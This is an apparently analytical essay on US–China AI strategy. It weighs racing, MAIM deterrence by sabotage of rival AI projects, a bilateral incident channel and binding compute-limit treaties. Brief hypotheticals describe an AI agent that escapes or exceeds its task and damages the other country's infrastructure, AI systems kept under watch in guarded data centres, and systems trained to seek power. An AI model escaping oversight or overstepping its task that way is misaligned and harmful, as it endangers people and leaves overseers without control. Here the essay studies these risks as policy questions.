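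It is less clear that a government would use the time a lead gives it to be cautious. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* quotes Bessent in May 2026 as saying that China was "trailing substantially", yet he rules out a pause. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump agreed to an incident channel with Xi but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. If Bessent is right, the lead helped to start the talks. But it has not made the administration willing to slow down, and a government that thinks any loss of its lead is dangerous cannot give up part of that lead to be cautious.

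Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by giving each outcome a value for the country making the choice. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that winning would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
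| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So the dangers, which take up much of the paper, do not defeat the case for racing as the table presents them. The paper's conclusion depends on its doubts about a decisive advantage and, above all, on the high value of cooperation in the last row. A country that races alone also cuts corners, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing for that reason only when both countries race, so they could have made more of the dangers. They leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

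### Deterrence by sabotage

A lead that convinced Beijing it could not catch up might also persuade it to attack. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI, build a strategy on this possibility. In January 2025, according to Transformer, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he and his co-authors warned that an attempt to win outright would provoke sabotage. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because the strategy still calls for the United States to compete in chips and drones and to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. But it rejects any bid for a monopoly on power.

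They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM each power threatens the other's most advanced AI projects. The trigger is a bid for dominance, above all an attempt to have AI develop better AI without human researchers. Such a project endangers rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If its makers keep control they may be able to dominate everyone else, and if they lose control everyone is in danger. A threatened state could respond with increasing force:

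- Espionage: it reads the developers' messages and gets into their devices and buildings.
- Covert sabotage: it steals a model, secretly spoils its training or makes chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattack: it deletes code or disables data centres and the power plants that supply them.
- Physical attack: it strikes the data centres or power plants themselves.
- Wider hostilities: it attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

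Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to believe these threats because attack is much easier than defence. No country can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hackers and bribed insiders could still get in afterwards. The attacker may also believe that its survival is at stake. If both governments understand this, then even without a treaty, neither has reason to start a project that the other will wreck.

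A state gains by carrying out the threat if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss it expects from retaliation. Suppose a rival's success would mean a loss of 100 for the state, and the project will succeed with probability d if left alone. If an attack stops the project with probability s and the expected loss from retaliation is C, attacking is worthwhile when 100 × d × s is greater than C. If covert sabotage works half the time and the expected loss from retaliation is 2, it is worthwhile once d is above 4 per cent. If a missile strike works 90 per cent of the time and that loss is 40, it is worthwhile only when d is above about 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of war.

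Historical examples give the threat less support. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. They also compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A government that fears a rival's project may still decide that an attack is too dangerous, or its attack may only delay the project.

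### Where deterrence could fail

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an act that both sides would recognise, such as a missile launch. Under MAIM, it threatens to strike first against a research project, and has to judge how dangerous the project is. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks on their own, and it is not obvious when such work would become a project that China could not tolerate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that MAIM works only if both governments already believe in it, since a government that has not understood the threat will not hold back.

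Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the problem and want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also think the threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. But clear warnings are hard to combine with covert sabotage. Training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, which they count as an advantage. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug loses time without learning that its rival has set a limit, and it could just as easily mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate.

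A state also cannot deter a project it does not know about, and better algorithms can make AI more capable without any new building for a satellite to photograph. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that a government could fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, since one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model, though they call this speculative.

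Large data centres may not remain essential either. As algorithms and chips improve, and developers learn to train one model across many sites, a project could surpass today's most advanced AI without presenting a single large target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use it to agree on ways of checking each other before development disperses. At best, then, deterrence gives states more time, as an American lead would.

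Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. AI companies are likely to improve their defences, partly by using AI to find flaws in their own software. In the earlier example, if the success rate of covert sabotage fell from 50 to 5 per cent, sabotage would be worthwhile only when d was above 40 per cent, close to the threshold for a missile strike. A state would then have no worthwhile way to act early, and by the time it was willing to act it might well choose missiles. Severe cyberattacks have been rare even in wars that involved countries with strong cyber forces.

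Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They advise states to develop better cyberattacks and to build data centres far from cities. They also want the powers to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Developers would then need security that stops terrorists from stealing a model but still lets a superpower sabotage it. A company cannot easily aim for that level of security, especially if terrorists gain AI tools that hack as well as a state does today.

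Deterrence might also make AI systems harder to control, because a country that relied on AI to police a hostile rival would have reason to train systems that seek power and work against large numbers of people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to war and they cannot tell which of the two is more likely to.

### What would show either view right or wrong

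The evidence for primacy would be strongest if the US government delayed a dangerous system, giving up some of its lead, and China still stayed behind, or if the Chinese government accepted limits because its prospects had worsened. The strategy would fail if the gap kept shrinking despite American efforts, or if a wider gap only made Beijing more determined. It would also fail if successive administrations held a large lead but never thought it safe to give up any of it.

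Deterrence implies that a country trying to fully automate AI research will be sabotaged before it finishes. If a country tried this openly and a capable rival did nothing, Hendrycks and colleagues would be wrong that MAIM is the default. If sabotage led to a military clash, they would be wrong that MAIM can be stable. They say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. But Bessent talks about outbuilding China and Gao about withholding rare earths, and neither threatens to disable the other side's projects. If a government cancelled a project or opened it to inspectors after a rival's warning, that would be good evidence for deterrence. The absence of any such project would be much weaker evidence, because cost or technical difficulty could explain it just as well.

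## The view that competitors can agree on narrow safeguards

Supporters of narrow safeguards want the American and Chinese governments to settle a few specific matters and go on competing over the rest. Sullivan holds this view, as do Brundage and Werner (2025) in their essay *America First Meets Safety First*, which proposes an "AI deal" between Washington and Beijing. For example, if an American AI agent went beyond its task and shut down part of China's power grid, neither an American lead nor a threat of sabotage would help Beijing learn that it was an accident.

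Brundage and Werner think Washington can slow China down but not stop it. China has more than enough skilled engineers, and the United States cannot keep computing power from it indefinitely. Ten times as much computing power also improves a model by much less than ten times. If China will have dangerous systems anyway, Americans' safety depends partly on how well Chinese developers handle them. This is true even if the United States keeps its lead, because a pathogen designed with the second-best model could kill as many people as one designed with the best.

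On this view, the United States and China both want humanity to survive, and both would gain from cheap and useful AI. Their interests conflict over who gains more and who holds power. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position. They competed to sell reactors to developing countries and looked for military advantages over each other, but they still signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines.

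Brundage and Werner also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. They fear that if the Party saw American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or combine China's AI companies into one national champion. Such reassurance is harder to provide than a hotline, because a promise not to interfere is easy to make insincerely and a government that expects the worst will not believe it.

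Their boldest claim, made in April 2025 and tested by the talks of 2026, was that Trump might be well suited to such a deal. He liked bargains based on shared interests, and he cared less than his predecessors about a liberal world order, which had long caused friction with China. He had also called AI "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control.

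### What rivals can share safely

Brundage and Werner argue that safety and capability are too intertwined for countries to share everything about safety while competing on capability. A more careful test is whether the rival could use the information to prevent a disaster, but not to build a stronger system or plan an attack. The disaster must also be one that would harm both countries, whoever causes it, or one of them will have no reason to act on what it learns.

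Repairing common software passes this test. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay for large-scale repairs to open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. If an American AI agent found a flaw in a program that hospitals in both countries run, and the US government published the repair, Chinese hospitals would become safer and Chinese developers would learn almost nothing about how to build such an agent. The repair would also show attackers where the flaw was, so hospitals would be in more danger until they installed it. American spies would lose a way into Chinese computers, which is probably the main drawback for the US government.

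A method for making AI agents reliably follow instructions through long tasks fails the test, although it sounds like a safety topic. An agent that follows its instructions is less likely to break into a stranger's computer by accident. But companies and armies also want reliable agents. If American researchers shared such a method, Chinese researchers could use it to improve their products and cyberweapons. Both countries would face fewer accidents, but each would also face a more capable rival.

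Bessent wants to discuss testing with China, and some information about testing is safe to share. The governments could tell each other when a developer must test a model, who sees the results and what happens if the model fails. None of this helps anyone build a better model. Sharing the tests themselves is riskier, because developers can use a realistic set of hacking exercises to train a model as well as to test it. Detailed results could also show a rival which attacks a model fails to resist. Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. That topic would be safe to discuss if the governments kept to procedures.

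### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as their presidents had agreed at a summit in San Francisco. According to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two sides had "in-depth, professional, and constructive" exchanges on technological risks, global governance and their respective concerns. This wording commits neither government to anything, and outsiders could verify only that the meeting took place.

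In Lima that November, Biden and Xi made a more substantial statement, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because both governments endorsed it, this is the firmest result of the talks so far. But the statement was not legally binding and did not define "control". A president with three minutes to accept or reject a machine's advice might be only nominally in control. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a violation, because it would consist of secret software or secret orders.

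The pledge may hold without inspectors, because neither leader has much to gain from breaking it. A president who let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would give up power and risk a nuclear war through a software error. The main exception is a government that might want automatic retaliation because it fears a first strike could kill its leaders. The pledge is therefore less reliable in a crisis, when it would matter most, than when the two countries feel fairly secure.

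According to Fudan University's analysis, the planned second round of talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025. The 2024 arrangements did not require a new administration to continue the talks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments described their agreement on AI quite differently. Bessent told CNBC that they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced only that the presidents had had constructive exchanges and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving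 its governance. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

The governments did agree on a general description of their relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials also used. But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that the White House also claimed agreement on Iran and North Korea, and that Chinese statements confirmed neither. An American announcement of an agreement with Xi is therefore weak evidence of one until Chinese officials confirm it.

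Both governments still had reasons to want talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US research organisation, describes China's reasons. When Anthropic gave a few organisations access to its Mythos model, Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. A protocol on misuse and crisis communication would reduce that danger. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to write rules and speed up deployment at the same time.

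Fear of terrorists and criminals was a convenient starting point for Washington. Fudan University's analysis notes that Bessent's version of the protocol shifted attention from threats between the two states to threats that third parties might pose to both. The protocol would constrain neither army. Yet Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world", which the analysis treats as an attempt to write global rules. Describing U.S. plans that way is at odds with Brundage and Werner's advice to reassure the Communist Party.

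Four months passed before officials met. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the meeting would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's talks with Trump at the White House. UDN's *川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制*, a Taiwanese report, describes the American proposal, under which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security and the two would try to agree on their common goals and threats. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the AI discussion had not covered American export controls.

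The Chinese announcement was much shorter. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the economic and trade talks and ends with a single sentence on AI. China's Commerce Ministry later counted the meeting as the first session of a new AI dialogue. The ministry says in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations and that He and Bessent lead it.

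This arrangement has advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and both presidents care about the trade talks. But neither Bessent nor He commands soldiers or supervises AI developers, and a new trade war could end the AI dialogue too. The governments kept the related subject of military crisis communications separate, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on it.

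After the summit, each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews quotes both texts on the dialogue and the channel, and Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* gives each government's position on what to call the technology.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
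| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The technology's name | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Beijing respects the American term but uses "AI" |

The American and Chinese texts closely match on substance, so evidence of the promise to set up a channel does not depend on one government's account. Only the meeting had a deadline, and holding it in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

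Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Bessent had proposed a channel for national-security incidents, but the published texts dropped that limit and did not replace it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. Neither government named the office that would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT. A government that stayed silent after a serious accident could therefore claim it had broken no promise.

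Even on the trivial question of the name, the American account went further than the Chinese one. The White House announced that both leaders had accepted the new term, but Beijing replied only that it respected the American usage and that the parties could go on seeking consensus.

The presidents also differed in tone. Xi said the two countries must ensure AI's development "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. VietNamNet reports that he later said he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and most of that on his new name for it. If so, officials did most of the work on the channel, and it may depend more on their continued interest than on the presidents'.

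Beijing accepted a narrow deal without giving up its larger aims. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked whether the new arrangement was closer to the American approach than to China's long-standing support for broad, multilateral rules. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to Washington. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the same spokesman calls the bilateral talks an important pathway to AI that benefits everyone.

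This is how narrow safeguards should work, since neither government had to accept the other's idea of where the talks should lead. But either side could be disappointed, because China may expect the channel to be a step towards UN rules, while Trump may see it as a reason not to adopt them.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries have "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue. He expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These were non-binding hopes for later meetings.

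China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for the two countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He wanted more cooperation in trade, science and technology, and people-to-people contacts. The specific plans for AI in the article, including the exchange of testing standards, come from Bessent's speech.

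Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes Trump as telling Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump also talked about Iran and farm exports. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was an easier subject than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

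The next day Bessent announced a far-reaching agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. These versions differ greatly in scope. If a drone chose and attacked a single vehicle, the first version would require a person to take part in that decision, while the others might not apply.

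"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who launches a hundred drones is involved in everything they do afterward, even if he can no longer control them. The Shenzhen understanding may therefore require much less of decision-makers than the nuclear statement does. Bessent is also the only source for the Shenzhen understanding. Xi's remark in September about human control makes it plausible that China agrees in principle, but he was speaking about AI's development in general, not about orders to his armed forces.

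A written text could build on a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by April 2025. Brundage and Werner point to this declaration and want the Pentagon to support it with practical confidence-building measures. Until the two armed forces agree on what counts as a "major" operation, neither could accuse the other of breaking the Shenzhen understanding.

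Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit. Supporters of narrow safeguards see these positions as compatible with the agreement, because they want countries to keep competing.

Trump's speech to the Asia-Pacific summit is harder to reconcile with the agreement. Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News, reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation and anything else that could control or restrain super intelligence, and promised not to let it happen. Taken literally, this would rule out the human-involvement rule that Bessent announced a day or so later. Trump probably meant international bodies and rules for American companies, because he also called for careful management of the technology's bad elements. That would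 still allow military rules and warnings between governments. But a shared standard for testing commercial models before release, which Bessent had described as an aim, could easily become the kind of restraint Trump promised to block.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Abiri's article in Caixin, published five days after the presidents met, still described the session as due that month. The talks in Shenzhen may have served as the session, since Bessent had said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two countries also created in 2026, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. No similar announcement is known for the AI dialogue.

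Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that Xi said in September he intended to go. The September texts do not commit the presidents to a further agreement on AI there. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, less than four weeks after the summit, so tariffs may take up much of their time.

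### Trust or free words

In 2024 the talks produced one sentence about nuclear weapons. They stalled in 2025, but after they resumed, the two governments agreed in 2026 on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and at least the American side now speaks of testing standards and military decisions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". He is one of several specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* who would count a simple exchange of information as progress. McGuire, who wants Washington to bargain from strength, agrees that talks can build confidence but thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

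A sceptic could point out that the two governments have started an AI dialogue twice, in Geneva and in Washington, and agreed in Beijing to hold one, but no announcement so far has required either country to change an order, cancel a weapon or delay a model. *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes the judgement that the May summit revealed how little progress the countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls.

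A promise should reassure a rival only to the extent that a government planning to break it would be less likely to make it than one planning to keep it. Suppose Washington sees an even chance that Beijing would keep a rule on human involvement. A Chinese government that meant to keep the rule might announce it 90 per cent of the time. One that meant to break it might do so 80 per cent of the time, because the announcement requires it to give nothing up. Hearing the announcement should then raise Washington's confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose Beijing publishes new orders to its army and cancels an autonomous weapon, which a sincere government would do 60 per cent of the time and an insincere one 10 per cent. Washington's confidence should then rise from 50 to 86 per cent. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma with the higher risks of disaster, caution made sense only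 for a country more than two thirds sure of its rival, so the orders and the cancellation would justify caution but the announcement alone would not.

But statements that are easy to make can still be useful when neither side has a reason to lie. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to know which side the other will take, so a wave of the hand is enough. An incident channel is partly like this. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged Chinese computers, Washington would usually want Beijing to know that it was an accident, and both governments would want the right official to answer the phone. Agreeing on which office to call and what counts as an incident would require little of them and help immediately. The main fault of the September agreement on this point is therefore its vagueness, which more talks could fix.

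Rules on military AI are different because each army could gain speed by secretly breaking them, so a statement alone proves little, and more meetings would not make it much stronger. Brundage and Werner accept that the two countries will eventually need ways to verify each other's commitments and think this will probably mean tracking the use of computing power.

Fudan University's analysis proposes the chip trade as another test of both sides' sincerity, and calls it the most consequential and readily verifiable one. Actions on chips do require sacrifice and are easy to see. But the case for narrow safeguards depends on keeping such disputes out of the safety talks, as the negotiators in New York did when they left export controls aside. If Beijing made looser chip controls a condition for a working incident channel, Washington would have to choose between a safeguard and its lead, and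 Trump has said he prefers the lead.

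## The view that only a binding joint arrangement will do

An incident channel between the United States and China helps after something has gone wrong. It would not stop either country from training a more powerful model, and it would be useless if the first serious accident were too severe to recover from. Supporters of a binding arrangement usually welcome warnings and statements, but they think the race will continue until the two countries limit development together.

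Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make this case through a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation, and fear that superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such answers are guesses, but governments guard against much smaller dangers in nuclear power. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set the treaty's limit well below the point where they expect danger.

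Acting alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A binding limit also changes each country's incentives. In the earlier example with the lower risks of disaster, a country that raced alone could expect 80, against 57 if both were cautious, so promises did not help. Suppose the other country would detect cheating with probability d, early enough to start racing itself. A cheater who is caught gets 42, so cheating is worth 80 − 38d on average, which is less than 57 once d exceeds about 61 per cent. If sanctions cut the caught cheater's result from 42 to 20, a 39 per cent chance of detection would be enough, but a hotline does little to raise that chance.

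### A ban set below today's best models

Members of the draft agreement would promise not to develop superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the draft limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used in training. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government would not have to prove its rival's intent or, as under MAIM, judge for itself how dangerous a project was.

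| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing, and only with listed techniques |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters of chips |
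| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |
| Research on better general-purpose training methods or more efficient AI chips | Banned, or allowed under supervision |
| AI for a particular use, such as diagnosis or self-driving cars | Allowed, in some cases above the training limits |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a cheat with one small hidden cluster would make slow progress. The upper limit is severe, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computation to train, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train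 a successor on the same scale.

The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they regret having to propose it. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, which sixteen chips could do in a week. A single invention can also cut the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. A limit on chips alone would therefore become less effective every year. Under the ban, members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and governments could pay some of them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for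 Soviet nuclear scientists.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

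The vetoes make it easier for both powers to join, but they also create a serious weakness. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the whole Council's consent, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own spies and on the draft's provisions for disputes and protective action. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, gives no state such a veto. The need for consensus could also make the ban hard to lift. It is meant to last until researchers have solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people give them, known as alignment, and have a years-long record of success. If only one power thought they had met this standard, the ban would presumably stay.

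Other states would join without a seat on the Council, at least at first. Members could buy AI chips and run large clusters under supervision, while outsiders normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. An outsider that still worked towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt its project. The draft keeps MAIM's threat of sabotage but ties it to published limits.

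Part of the design is already out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do enough AI research to matter, so inspectors could concentrate on training. OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks on their own. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement must also control what existing models do, which would require much closer monitoring than the draft describes.

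Supporters of a binding agreement know that neither government is ready to sign one, and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel of September 2026 could be one of these.

### A shared ceiling that rises

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different design in *AI 2040*, which calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, called Plan A, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how. Its writer contributed to the scenario but gives only his own opinion in the post.

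The US and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029 and start with chips. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train stronger models there, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together and by the same amount. Everyone in the world can use the results.

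In 2035 the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, at about the level of the most gifted humans. Enormous numbers of AI systems then work on alignment and other problems inside guarded data centres, while people and other AI systems watch them. The plan assumes that these systems cannot escape, but it does not assume that they are trustworthy. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040, once researchers are confident that they have solved alignment. The 2040 date is partly a storytelling device, and Astral Codex Ten would wait until 2100 if alignment took that long.

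Plan A predicts that China would agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. McGuire thinks Beijing must give up hope of winning before it will agree, but the two arguments concern different bargains. A limit that froze an American lead would give Beijing little, while a common ceiling would let China catch up. The difficulty would then be persuading Washington to give up a lead that Trump and Bessent regard as the country's main protection. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario assumes a wise American president.

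The two designs differ most over AI at the level of top human experts. The draft agreement tries to stop development before such systems exist, whereas Plan A builds them in vast numbers and uses them for alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this research an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be uncontrollable or unable to solve the problem. Supporters of Plan A reply that expert-level systems would still be similar enough to today's for existing safety methods to help, and that a very long halt would probably collapse before anyone solved alignment.

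The draft agreement and Plan A also differ in what each country would have after a breakdown. If the draft agreement broke down in 2036, both countries would still have models not much better than those they had when they signed. Under Plan A, both would by then have AIs that do research as well as the best humans, so a breakout could succeed much sooner. Plan A is therefore safer only if it makes a breakdown much less likely.

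### The price of delay

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Hospitals could keep using their diagnostic tools and companies could keep using their chatbots, but developing a new general-purpose model that was better at designing drugs would probably require a training run that the agreement bans. If AI turned out to be very useful but never dangerous, the world would lose large benefits without preventing any harm.

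Plan A offers a more attractive bargain. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, the economy would roughly double every year during the slowdown, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The promise of growth answers people who expect AI to transform the economy, because the systems that create the danger would also create the growth. It is less persuasive to someone who expects modest progress and dislikes the restrictions.

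Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that better AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason not to wait too long, but says a delay of decades would still be justified.

### Chinese, UN and British plans

The two designs would give most countries little say. The bodies that China and the United Nations have set up are open to many more countries, but none of them limits what a developer may build.

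At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared infrastructure, common standards and help for developing countries. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that at the next conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation. China's planning commission also announced a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. Participants in a private discussion summarised in the paper noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. They thought the organisation had more to do with appearances than with clear commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models. Such releases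 would make a joint limit harder to enforce.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's 40-member scientific panel. In July 2026 the panel presented its first report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first such forum to seat all 193 member states. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence. The panel could still give the United States and China an account of the danger that neither government wrote. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and has no mandate for a third session.

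A forum of all states is unlikely to produce a limit soon, as consultations before the Geneva meeting suggest. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, and many fear missing out on AI more than its growth.

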